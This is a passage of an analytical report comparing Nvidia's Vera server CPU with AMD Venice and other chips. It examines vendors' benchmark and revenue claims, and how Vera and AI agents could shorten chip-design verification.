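The Venice figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core Epyc 9996 'Venice' claims up to a 3.4x jump*, the Intel core count from ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*, and the details of Amazon's chip from AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026). Dashes mark missing figures.

| Chip | Cores | Peak memory bandwidth | Rated power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 1.2 TB/s | 250–450 W | Shipping; Oracle rents it out |
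| AMD Venice, EPYC 9996 | 256 | 1.6 TB/s | 600 W | Shipping |
| AMD Venice, EPYC 9686F | 96 | 1.6 TB/s | 500 W | Shipping |
| Intel Clearwater Forest | up to 288 | about 0.77 TB/s | – | Launched earlier in 2026 |
| Amazon Graviton 5 | 192 | about 0.84 TB/s | – | For rent on Amazon's cloud |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | – | – | Announced |

The bandwidth figures for Clearwater Forest and Graviton 5 assume 12 memory channels at the fastest speed each chip supports.

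Vera's advantage over Venice in memory bandwidth depends on which Venice chip and which memory a customer buys. Venice reaches 1.6 TB/s only with MRDIMMs, which are faster than ordinary DDR5 modules but use more power. With ordinary modules at 8,000 million transfers per second, its 16 channels provide about 1.0 TB/s, less than Vera. With MRDIMMs, the 256-core model has 6.4 GB/s per core, under half of Vera's 14 GB/s, but the 96-core model has 17 GB/s.

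ServeTheHome wrote in July that Nvidia had "at best, a short window of opportunity" before AMD's Venice arrived. Nvidia may have had no lead at all with companies that had to wait until autumn for a Vera server, because xpu.pub was already describing Venice as "now-shipping" when AMD revealed the first models in July. However, AMD is releasing the range in stages, and it will not ship in full until 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*. Models with 8 to 128 cores, for smaller servers, are due in the first half of that year.

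AMD's closest competitor to Vera is Verano, planned for the second half of 2027. It will have up to 72 cores, a peak clock speed of 5 GHz and LPDDR5X memory on the same kind of removable module that Vera uses. AMD intends it for servers that host GPUs, which are also Vera's main use.

Intel designed Clearwater Forest for density, using small "efficiency" cores, so it suits work that splits into many independent pieces better than an agent waiting for one result. ServeTheHome expected both Clearwater Forest and AMD's 192-core Turin to beat Vera in total throughput. Diamond Rapids, Intel's successor to Granite Rapids with full-sized cores, would be a more direct rival for speed per core. But the October and November tests by Phoronix, Tom's Hardware and the Bristol researchers all used Granite Rapids, not Diamond Rapids.

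Direct comparisons of Vera with the other two Arm chips are also scarce. AMD tested Graviton 5 in July on a server rented from Amazon, and published a separate comparison of Venice with Arm's AGI CPU, but neither included Vera.

### Where Nvidia's Venice figures came from

In August 2026, Nvidia claimed that Vera had up to 1.5 times the per-core performance of Venice on four programs from the SPEC integer suite, covering compilation, code checking and Python. Nvidia measured Vera but estimated Venice's scores on these programs. According to its footnote, it based the estimates on a total Venice score of 2,070 and its own measurements of Turin.

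The total of 2,070 probably came from AMD. A few days after Nvidia published its SPEC results in July, AMD ran the same suite on Venice with the same version of the GCC compiler. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD claimed 2.2 times Vera's throughput with the 256-core chip. The total is consistent with that claim, since it is 2.24 times Nvidia's score of 925 for two Vera processors.

The rest of the estimate can be reconstructed from the published scores:

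1. Two 256-core Venice chips have 512 cores, so a score of 2,070 is 4.04 points per core.
2. Nvidia measured 3.51 points per core for Turin, so a Venice core does about 15% more work.
3. If every program speeds up by that same 15%, Nvidia's largest lead over Turin, 1.8 times, shrinks to between 1.5 and 1.6 times.

This agrees with Nvidia's claim, allowing for rounding. The assumption in the third step is weak, though, because a new core rarely speeds up every program equally. If AMD improved compilation or Python by more than the average, Vera's lead on those programs is smaller than Nvidia estimated. Over the whole suite, the same scores put Vera's per-core performance at 1.30 times AMD's (5.26 / 4.04).

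Nvidia's choice of rival chip matters more than this assumption. The 256-core chip uses Zen 6c, a compact version of AMD's new core, and runs at up to 4.1 GHz. AMD also sells Venice chips with fewer, full-sized Zen 6 cores that reach 5 GHz. AMD claims that a 96-core model with these cores does 1.2 times as much work per core as Vera in the SPEC integer test. At that rate, two of them would score about 1,210, 31% more than two Veras, so AMD would lead in both speed per core and total throughput. No Turin model beat Vera on both measures in the official SPEC results.

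AMD used Nvidia's own results for Vera but ran its own tests of Venice, at 600 W per processor, compared with a maximum of 450 W for Vera. Tom's Hardware's test of the 96-core EPYC 9686F also favoured the AMD chip, which makes AMD's claim more credible. Nvidia's August comparison therefore holds, at most, for AMD's densest chip.

### AMD's rack estimate

AMD prefers to compare whole racks. In June 2026, before it had published any measurements against Vera, it estimated that a 100 kW rack of 256-core Venice chips would do 3.3 times the work of a Vera rack. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) gives the steps:

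1. AMD took its published test results for a server with two Grace chips.
2. It multiplied all of them by 1.63, Vera's average lead over Grace in Phoronix's May tests, to estimate a two-processor Vera server.
3. It estimated a Venice server at about 1.7 times the performance of one with two 192-core Turin chips, the EPYC 9965.
4. From the processors' power ratings and estimates for other components, it calculated that a Venice server draws 1.41 times as much power as a Vera server. A 100 kW rack therefore holds 0.71 times as many.
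5. It multiplied each server's performance by the number of servers in the rack.

| Workload (Vera rack = 1) | EPYC 9965 rack | Venice rack |
|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017, integer | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Server-side Java | 2.93 | 3.76 |
| Web serving (NGINX) | 2.37 | 3.30 |
| Key-value storage (Redis) | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| In-memory caching (Memcached) | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| Relational databases | 2.91 | 4.05 |
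| Average (geometric mean) | 2.37 | 3.30 |

The second step is the weakest because AMD applied Phoronix's average, which came from a different mix of programs, unchanged to web serving and caching. Vera's gain over Grace varies widely between programs. In March, Nvidia claimed gains of 1.8 to 2.2 times for scripting, compilation and data analysis, according to Tom's Hardware. Using those numbers instead of 1.63 would lower AMD's average from 3.3 to between 2.4 and 3.0.

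AMD's later measurements also cast doubt on the estimate. The SPEC row implies that one Venice server does about 3.4 times the work of a Vera server (2.40 / 0.71), but in July AMD claimed only 2.2 times. The July test used the 2026 edition of SPEC instead of the 2017 one, which may explain part of the difference. If the July result is more representative, the rack advantage in SPEC is about 1.6 times.

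The June document is also internally inconsistent. Its rack figures imply that each core of the 256-core chip does 1.16 times the work of a Vera core, yet a separate table puts the 96-core Venice, which has fewer cores competing for power, at only 1.11 times. AMD calls the projections "directional", and they are best read as rough indications.

The power assumption, however, looks fair to Nvidia. The processors' ratings alone give a ratio of 1.33 (600 W against 450 W), but AMD used 1.41, which reduces the number of its own servers in the rack. Adding Nvidia's estimates for memory power gives almost the same ratio.

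### The core or the rack?

Which CPU comes out ahead depends largely on the unit of comparison. The next table uses the July SPEC results for both Venice chips and AMD's estimate of server power.

| Unit (Vera = 1) | 256-core Venice | 96-core Venice |
|---|---|---|
| Per core | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Per two-processor server | 2.24 | 1.31 |
| Per 100 kW rack | 1.59 | 0.93 |

Nvidia compares Vera with AMD's 256-core chip per core, the only row in which Vera wins. AMD compares the same two chips per rack, where all 256 of its slower cores count. The last column is less familiar because neither company advertises it. The fast 96-core Venice beats Vera per core and per server but falls slightly behind at equal power. The power result assumes that AMD ran the chip at 600 W. The production model is rated at 500 W, so its efficiency may be better than the table suggests.

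AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* argues for comparing CPUs by the rack, because more cores within a fixed power supply can serve more agents, while NVIDIA argues for comparing them by the core, because extra cores do not shorten any agent's wait. AMD's tests illustrate both points. In July, AMD recorded the commands that agents issued in five kinds of work, including software development and document processing, and replayed them on several chips until throughput stopped rising. The 256-core Venice scored 4.451, Graviton 5 scored 2.505 and the 128-core EPYC 9755 scored 2.317. Venice thus did 1.92 times the work of the 9755 with twice as many cores, or about 4% less per core. A customer who moved from the 9755 to the densest Venice could run nearly twice as many agents, but on a full machine each agent would work no faster.

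An AMD customer could leave some cores idle so that the others run faster. Nvidia objects that this wastes expensive memory, because operators typically buy a certain amount per core, and 8 GB goes unused for each idle core. But the active cores can use all of the server's memory, so memory is wasted only if their programs don't need the extra capacity.

### Chips, servers and racks

Nvidia sells Vera in three main forms. The most common is the host processor for Rubin GPUs, usually in the NVL72 rack described earlier. The second is an ordinary server with one or two Vera chips and no GPU, cooled by air or liquid. GamesBeat's *Nvidia touts adoption for Vera CPU from world's tech leaders* (2026) lists 18 suppliers of Vera systems, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. The third is BlueField-4 STX, a storage processor that contains Vera.

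The third main form is the Vera CPU Rack, a liquid-cooled cabinet that holds up to 256 of the chips. NVIDIA specifies up to 400 TB of memory and about 300 TB/s of combined memory bandwidth on its product page. At the highest power setting, the processors alone would draw about 115 kW, so a full rack would exceed the 100 kW in AMD's comparison unless the operator chose a lower setting.

The claimed capacity of 22,500 environments per rack assumes one per core, but the practical number depends on what they are running. With the 200 TB of memory that Nvidia recommends, each environment would have about 9 GB, enough for many coding tasks. Operators could run more than one per core if most were idle, or fewer if each was compiling a large program.

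Nvidia's other headline claim for the rack, made in March, was a sixfold gain in CPU throughput. Tom's Hardware reported it without naming the comparison system. The number may be the product of two claims in Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Become The Worlds Leading CPU Supplier*, that Vera has 1.5 times the performance per core and four times the density per rack of x86 systems (1.5 × 4 = 6). If so, most of the gain comes from fitting more processors into a rack, which liquid cooling makes possible. AMD's customers can use liquid cooling too. Nvidia, which elsewhere compares cores, here compares racks of equal size, while AMD compares racks of equal power.

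### Who has bought Vera?

Nvidia describes its customers' involvement with Vera in several ways, not all of which mean a purchase. At the end of May 2026, it listed Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, ByteDance, Oracle and the New York Stock Exchange, among others, as "exploring" Vera. GamesBeat's report on the announcement said Anthropic was "evaluating adding Vera" for CPU-heavy work. Because Anthropic was still evaluating Vera two weeks after one of the first systems was delivered to it by hand, that delivery was not evidence of a large order.

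In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that SpaceXAI would deploy Vera CPUs. Its November results, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), add several companies to the list of those "building with" the chip.

| Company | Public position on standalone Vera CPUs |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Rents them to cloud customers |
| Meta | Agreed by March to deploy several generations of Nvidia CPU-only systems; plans to expand its use of Vera |
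| SpaceXAI | Will deploy them, according to Nvidia |
| Amazon | Received its first system in August; "building with" Vera |
| OpenAI, CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Verda | "Building with" Vera |
| New York Stock Exchange | Says it will use them to expand capacity, though Nvidia listed it as "exploring" |
| Perplexity | Tested them and is "looking to deploy" |
| Anthropic | Evaluating them in May; no deployment announced in November |

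Oracle is the clearest case because anyone with an account can rent the chip. "Building with" could mean anything from a pilot project to thousands of servers, and Nvidia has not published order sizes for any of these customers.

Anthropic will probably use Vera even if it buys no standalone Vera servers. In November, Nvidia reported that it had expanded Anthropic's access, through cloud providers, to Vera Rubin systems, which include the CPU. News reports that call Anthropic a Vera customer may be correct in that sense, but they are not evidence that it has bought Vera to run agents.

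Deliveries of Vera Rubin systems began in early August, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, and by November racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the large cloud companies put the systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. There is no count for Vera on its own. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that Nvidia did not disclose how many Vera Rubin systems it had shipped or their average price.

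### What Nvidia earns from CPUs

In May 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the company had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year". Nvidia's financial year ends in January 2027. Nvidia later clarified that the forecast includes both Grace and Vera, whether sold alone or inside GPU systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU*. Wccftech had reported that it covered only standalone CPUs, and heise online's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider* attributed all of it to Vera.

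The clarification makes the $20 billion much weaker evidence of demand for standalone Vera. A customer who orders an NVL72 gets Vera with it and cannot choose an AMD chip instead. Dean McCarron of Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor sales, told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia was already on track to deliver nearly 4 million CPUs in its GPU systems this financial year. Leaked Morgan Stanley estimates put the price of a Vera in these systems at about $5,000. Four million CPUs at that price would bring in the full $20 billion without any standalone sales.

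For chips sold inside a larger system, CPU revenue also depends on how Nvidia divides the system's price. If it assigns more of a rack's price to the CPUs and less to the GPUs, its CPU revenue rises even though the customer pays the same. McCarron similarly said that reaching $20 billion depends on demand and "pricing/revenue allocation".

Nvidia's published results cannot confirm the forecast because they do not show CPU revenue separately. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The data-centre total combines CPUs with GPUs and networking equipment, and the August results had no separate line for CPUs either. The $20 billion in Shilov's (2026) headline, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, is a different figure for one quarter's revenue from the whole Vera Rubin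 platform, most of which presumably comes from GPUs.

Tom's Hardware values the x86 market at about $30 billion a year. Nvidia's $20 billion would come on top of that and make up about 40% of the combined $50 billion. It would equal two thirds of AMD's and Intel's sales, but the article's headline is wrong to suggest that Nvidia would have taken that share from them. Mercury Research estimates that AMD and Intel shipped nearly 20 million server processors in 2025, at average prices of about $1,325 for AMD and $1,125 for Intel. Four million Nvidia CPUs would be a smaller share of units, about a sixth of the combined number, at roughly four times the price.

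Nvidia's own forecast is the largest. Kress said Vera opens a $200 billion market that the company had never addressed, which heise online reports as an annual figure. That is more than six times the present x86 server market, so the forecast depends on agents greatly increasing demand for CPUs. Nvidia has an interest in predicting that growth, and its financial results would support the forecast better if they showed how many Vera chips customers buy without a GPU.

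## How does Nvidia use Vera to design its next chips, and what does a 1.5 times speedup mean?

Nvidia is moving the software that checks its future CPUs and GPUs onto Vera servers. On selected jobs, it measured up to 1.5 times the performance of another processor. At that maximum, a nine-hour job would take six hours. Designing a whole chip speeds up much less, because a faster CPU does not shorten the time engineers spend writing tests and tracing faults. Industry surveys suggest an overall gain of perhaps 4%. Even if engineers spent all their verification time waiting for computers, the gain would be 20%.

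### From a written description to silicon

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design and check chips. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens are its three largest suppliers. A new processor goes through roughly these steps:

1. Engineers choose the architecture and microarchitecture, such as the instruction set, the number of cores and the sizes of the caches.
2. They describe the chip at the register-transfer level (RTL). This is text, much like a program, that specifies what each register holds and how its contents change at every tick of the clock.
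3. They verify the RTL, which means checking that it behaves as the specification requires.
4. Synthesis software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates, and other programs give each gate a position and connect the gates with wires.
5. Sign-off programs check that signals arrive on time and that the layout follows the factory's rules.
6. The company sends the finished layout to the factory, a moment known as tapeout.

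Steps 4 and 5 are called implementation. In practice the steps overlap, so a bug that turns up late in verification can force engineers to redo part of the layout. A bug that turns up after tapeout can delay the chip by months, because the factory may have to make it again.

### Simulation, formal verification and regression

Logic simulation runs the RTL as if it were a program. The engineer supplies inputs, the simulator calculates every register's value at each clock tick, and a test compares the results with the expected ones. Each test checks the design only for the inputs it uses.

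Formal verification treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra. An engineer writes a property, a statement that must always be true, and a solver searches for inputs that would make it false. The solver may find such inputs, prove that there are none, or run out of time.

Regression testing means rerunning a large set of existing tests after each change to check whether it broke something that used to work.

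A small example shows what a proof can add. Suppose a circuit has to keep a program within the first million bytes of memory. For each request of 1 to 64 bytes, it adds the starting address to the length and allows the request if the sum is no more than 1,000,000. The designer gave the sum 32 bits, so it can't exceed 4,294,967,295. A request for 10 bytes at address 4,294,967,290 should give 4,294,967,300, but the circuit loses the overflow and gets 4, so it allows a request it should have blocked.

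With random 32-bit addresses, only about one request in 130 million triggers this bug. A million random simulations would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. An experienced engineer would test addresses near the top of the range, but that depends on someone thinking of it.

To check this formally, the engineer would write the property "if the circuit allows a request, the starting address is below 1,000,000". The solver would return a request like the one above as a counterexample. Once the designer widened the sum to 33 bits, the solver could prove the property for all 275 billion combinations of address and length without trying them one by one.

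Formal verification gets harder as circuits grow, because each extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states. Engineers therefore mostly prove properties of small blocks and simulate the chip as a whole. A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down.

### Why this work still runs on CPUs

A simulator must finish each tick before it can calculate the next. Within a tick, only some parts of the circuit change, and each part follows different rules, so the program jumps around a large body of code and data. GPUs handle such irregular work badly. Engineers can divide a simulated chip among several cores, but the parts exchange signals constantly, so the cores lose time waiting for each other.

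Formal solvers are also hard to run in parallel. A solver typically picks a value for one unknown, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Each step depends on the last, and the branches are hard to predict. NVIDIA lists logic simulation, formal verification and "portions of digital implementation" as work that often depends on fast individual cores and efficient memory.

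A regression can run thousands of separate tests at once, but it can't finish before its longest test does. Suppose a regression has 10,000 tests that average an hour each, and the longest takes 12 hours. On 2,000 cores, the work would average five hours per core, but the engineers would still wait 12 hours for the last result. Doubling the number of cores would not shorten that wait, while cores 1.5 times as fast would cut it to eight hours.

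### What Nvidia announced in July 2026

In its post of 26 July, Nvidia said it was deploying Vera throughout the EDA workflows for its next CPUs and GPUs. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that Tim Costa, the Nvidia vice president responsible for computational engineering, told journalists these workflows include simulation, formal verification and physical implementation. A photograph in the post shows a Vera cluster in Nvidia's Portland data centre, but the post does not give the number of servers installed.

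The performance claim covers two programs, Cadence's formal verification tool Jasper and Synopsys's simulator VCS. Both showed "up to 1.5x higher performance on selected workloads" in what Nvidia called early testing. According to the post, the VCS test used the same number of cores.

Several news reports made the result sound broader than it was. SiliconANGLE left out "up to". *NVIDIA deploys Vera CPU to speed chip design tools* (Mitchell, 2026) presented the equal core count as applying to both programs. The headline *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Slashes Chip Verification Times at Cadence and Synopsys* (Mujtaba, 2026) placed the gains at the two software companies, but Nvidia ran the tests. The companies' role is to adapt their software to Vera.

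The post leaves out most of what an engineer would need to judge the result:

- the processor that Vera was compared with
- the number and kind of jobs, and how Nvidia selected them
- the typical gain, as opposed to the highest
- the running times in hours or minutes
- the number of cores in the Jasper test
- how busy each machine was during the tests

The core count matters partly because of licence costs. Companies commonly license EDA programs by the number of copies that run at the same time, and the licences can cost more than the servers. Faster cores get more work out of each licence, so a company needs fewer licences than it would with a larger number of slow cores.

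### Which processor did Vera beat?

Two reports partly identify the system Nvidia compared with Vera. Nvidia's slide, which Mujtaba reproduced, labels the slower system "NVIDIA Production Solution", presumably the servers on which Nvidia already ran this work. Burt reported that Costa compared Vera with AMD's "Epyc Torrent" systems. AMD has no server generation of that name, so this is probably a mishearing of "Turin". If both reports are right, Nvidia has been designing its chips on AMD processors, and Vera lets it stop buying those processors from a competitor.

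Turin is a family of chips, however, and the speedup depends heavily on which model Vera is compared with. The SPEC suite contains two programs for chip design. In the official results, Vera did 1.49 times as much work per core as the 128-core EPYC 9755 on ABC, which optimises and checks logic circuits, and 1.30 times as much on VPR, which places and connects them. If Nvidia's older servers use the 9755, a gain of up to 1.5 times is about what one would expect from these results.

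Vera's lead per core over the 64-core EPYC 9575F was only 7% across the whole suite with the compilers used in the official results. A gain of 1.5 times over that chip would be much more impressive. Chip designers have a good reason to buy such fast-core models because of licence costs, and those that already own them should not expect Nvidia's result.

The gain may grow as the software improves. On the day of the announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said that work to optimise Jasper and VCS for Vera was still in progress. The software companies had a head start, though, because Synopsys (2025) was already adapting more than 15 of its products to Grace, including functional verification. By March 2026, Synopsys (2026) listed VCS among its tools for Arm-based machines.

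### How much sooner would a chip be finished?

The formula for partial speedup (Amdahl's law) also applies to a design schedule, where f is the share of the schedule during which the project is waiting for these jobs. The table is for a 24-month design in which these jobs all run 1.5 times as fast.

| Share spent waiting | Where the share comes from | New schedule | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
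| 10.5% | Rough estimate from surveys | 23.2 months | 4% |
| 30% | Illustration | 21.6 months | 11% |
| 50% | All of verification | 20.0 months | 20% |
| 60% | Illustration | 19.2 months | 25% |

The best public data come from a long-running industry survey, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which had 604 participants. It found that verification takes roughly half of project time, including planning, writing tests and finding the causes of failures. The time spent waiting for a computer is therefore far less than half.

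The proportion has changed little over two decades. Siemens reported an average of 49% in 2007 and 56% in both 2010 and 2012, although some projects spent more than 80% of their time on verification. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against directly comparing surveys from before and after 2024, because the organisers changed how they recruit participants.

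SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives a narrower figure from an older survey in the series, reporting that verification engineers spend 21% of their time creating tests and running simulations. The 10.5% in the table is 21% of one half.

That estimate could be too high or too low. It includes the human work of creating tests, which makes it too high, and a faster simulation may not bring tapeout any closer if engineers have other work to do while it runs. But the estimate measures only engineers' working hours, so it misses the time a long simulation can delay a project overnight. Nvidia knows how long these jobs delay its own projects, so it could replace the estimate with a real figure.

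The table also shows Vera's best case because it applies the highest reported gain to every job. If the typical gain were 1.25 times, a project that spent 30% of its schedule waiting would speed up by 6% instead of 11%.

A company may prefer to keep the schedule and run more tests, an option Nvidia's post also mentions. Better testing is needed. Only 14% of projects got a working chip from their first silicon in 2024, according to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), and the 2026 study found a further decline.

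But running 50% more tests will find fewer than 50% more bugs, because the easy bugs turn up early. In the memory example, going from a million random tests to 1.5 million raises the chance of finding the bug from about 0.8% to 1.1%. One well-chosen test or one formal property would raise that chance far more. Extra computing power is most useful when engineers already know what they want to check but lack the machine time to do it.

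### Does each generation help build the next?

Nvidia describes the deployment as a "continuous feedback loop" in which each generation of its chips helps to build the next. Its next CPU, Rosa, has a new core called Rigel. Costa said Nvidia was already using Vera to help design Rosa, which Burt says will launch in 2028 as part of Nvidia's Feynman data-centre platform.

In a post on 7 July, NVIDIA described Rigel as another Armv9.2 core, with higher performance than Olympus in the same silicon area, better instruction delivery, a larger L2 cache and more efficient memory handling. The post gives no numbers for any of these.

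One part of the loop is that faster chips shorten the design of their successors, though the time saved shrinks with each round. Suppose a 24-month design includes 7.2 months of waiting for jobs, the 30% case in the table, and every new generation runs those jobs 1.5 times as fast. The schedule falls to 21.6 months, then 20.0, then 18.9. However fast the CPUs become, the schedule can't fall below the 16.8 months of other work.

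Chip designs are also growing, which offsets the gain from a faster CPU. Costa told journalists that single packages are approaching a trillion transistors. If Rosa needs 1.5 times as much simulation as Vera did, a CPU that is 1.5 times as fast will take just as long to finish it.

This part of the loop does not depend on Nvidia making the CPU. If AMD's claim for its 96-core Venice is right, that chip does 1.2 times as much work per core as Vera in SPEC, and Nvidia's engineers might finish their jobs sooner by buying Venice. Making its own chips may still save Nvidia money, which is a separate benefit.

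Owning the design does help with the other part of the loop, which is information. Nvidia's engineers can run VCS on Vera, see where the core stalls and change the next core accordingly. Few outside customers could give them such detailed access to a demanding workload. The timing limits how much this can help Rosa, though. Nvidia announced Rigel's main improvements almost three weeks before it announced the deployment, and it is probably too late to rethink the basic structure of a core due in 2028. Lessons from running EDA on Vera are more likely to shape software, late adjustments to Rosa and the core after Rigel.

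Arm designed processors on its own technology before Nvidia did. In an undated post about adding Nvidia's Grace to its data centres, Arm reported running tens of thousands of Arm cores there, most of them of its older Neoverse N1 design. Arm said this let it complete more RTL simulations per night than other servers would have, though it gave no figures. At the time, it was still working with software companies to move the more demanding implementation tools to Arm processors, which helps explain why Nvidia's deployment across the whole workflow is news.

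### What GPUs contribute

GPUs speed up some other parts of chip design by much more than 1.5 times. A circuit simulator such as Synopsys's PrimeSim SPICE calculates voltages and currents, whereas a logic simulator handles only ones and zeros. Calculating voltages and currents requires solving large systems of equations, which suits a GPU. Synopsys (2026) reported an 18-fold speedup for PrimeSim, and NVIDIA supplied the three other GPU results below.

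| Work | Change | Claimed speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Logic simulation and formal verification | Vera replaces another CPU | up to 1.5 |
| Electromagnetic simulation (Keysight) | Adds GPUs | up to 10 |
| Circuit simulation (PrimeSim SPICE) | Adds GPUs | about 18 |
| Calculating lithography patterns (Samsung) | Adds GPUs | up to 20 |
| Quantum chemistry for chip materials | Adds GPUs | up to 50 |

The rows measure different things. The VCS test used equal numbers of cores, while Synopsys compared a system with GPUs to one without and did not specify how many processors either had. A machine with several GPUs also costs far more than one without.

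According to SiliconANGLE, Cadence made design verification 15 times as fast with a new GPU library. The library solves systems of equations for physical simulation, so the figure probably refers to checks of heat or electrical behaviour, not to the logic checks that Jasper and VCS perform.

### What AI agents contribute

AI agents could shorten a design by more than either kind of processor because they take over work that people do. At the Design Automation Conference in July, Synopsys demonstrated an agent for the whole verification cycle. It works in a loop:

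1. The main agent reads the specification, the design and the existing tests, and divides the goal into smaller tasks.
2. Specialised agents write a test plan and new tests.
3. Simulators and other tools run the tests.
4. The agents trace the causes of failures and look for parts of the design that the tests have not yet reached.
5. They write more tests and repeat the process until they reach the target.

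Synopsys claims that this produces validated RTL up to 50 times as fast as "traditional verification workflows", which it doesn't define further. At 50 times the speed, three weeks of round-the-clock work would take about ten hours. Customers were still evaluating the agent in July, and Synopsys planned to release it in the second half of the year.

Synopsys also claims a 20% improvement in coverage, the proportion of a design's code or listed behaviours that the tests have exercised. It is unclear whether the 20% is relative, which would raise 75% coverage to 90%, or in percentage points, which would raise it to 95%. More importantly, coverage does not measure correctness. In the memory example, a few ordinary requests would exercise every line of the faulty circuit without revealing the bug. So an agent that aims for high coverage still needs good properties and reliable expected results,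 which someone has to check.

The other two large suppliers have similar products. Cadence (2026) planned to give early customers a fully autonomous version of its ChipStack agent in the second half of the year. Siemens' *Self verifying EDA AI agents* (2026) describes an agent, launched in March, that coordinates tools from RTL generation to circuit-board design. In July, Siemens added agents that check their own work. Futurum's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (2026) describes the conference as the point when such agents moved from helping with single tasks to working alone for long periods.

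Most engineering teams have not gone that far. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of survey participants used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the share using agents may be lower than 82.8%. Participants named integration with existing tools, data quality, and trust as the main obstacles, rather than cost.

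If agents do spread, a faster CPU becomes more valuable. The 24-month design includes 7.2 months of waiting for jobs and 16.8 months of other work. If agents halved the other work, they would save 8.4 months, compared with Vera's 2.4, and cut the schedule to 15.6 months. Jobs would then take up 46% of the schedule, so running them 1.5 times as fast would speed up the whole design by 18% instead of 11%. Agents are also likely to start more simulations than people do, because they can work all night and try many fixes at once.

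Chip verification may therefore be one of the better cases for Nvidia's argument about agents and CPUs. A coding agent's tool calls are mostly short, and only part of their running time depends on core speed. A verification agent waits for simulators and solvers that can keep a core busy for hours. Nvidia has not yet published a test comparing a complete verification agent on Vera and on a rival CPU, which would measure the benefit directly.
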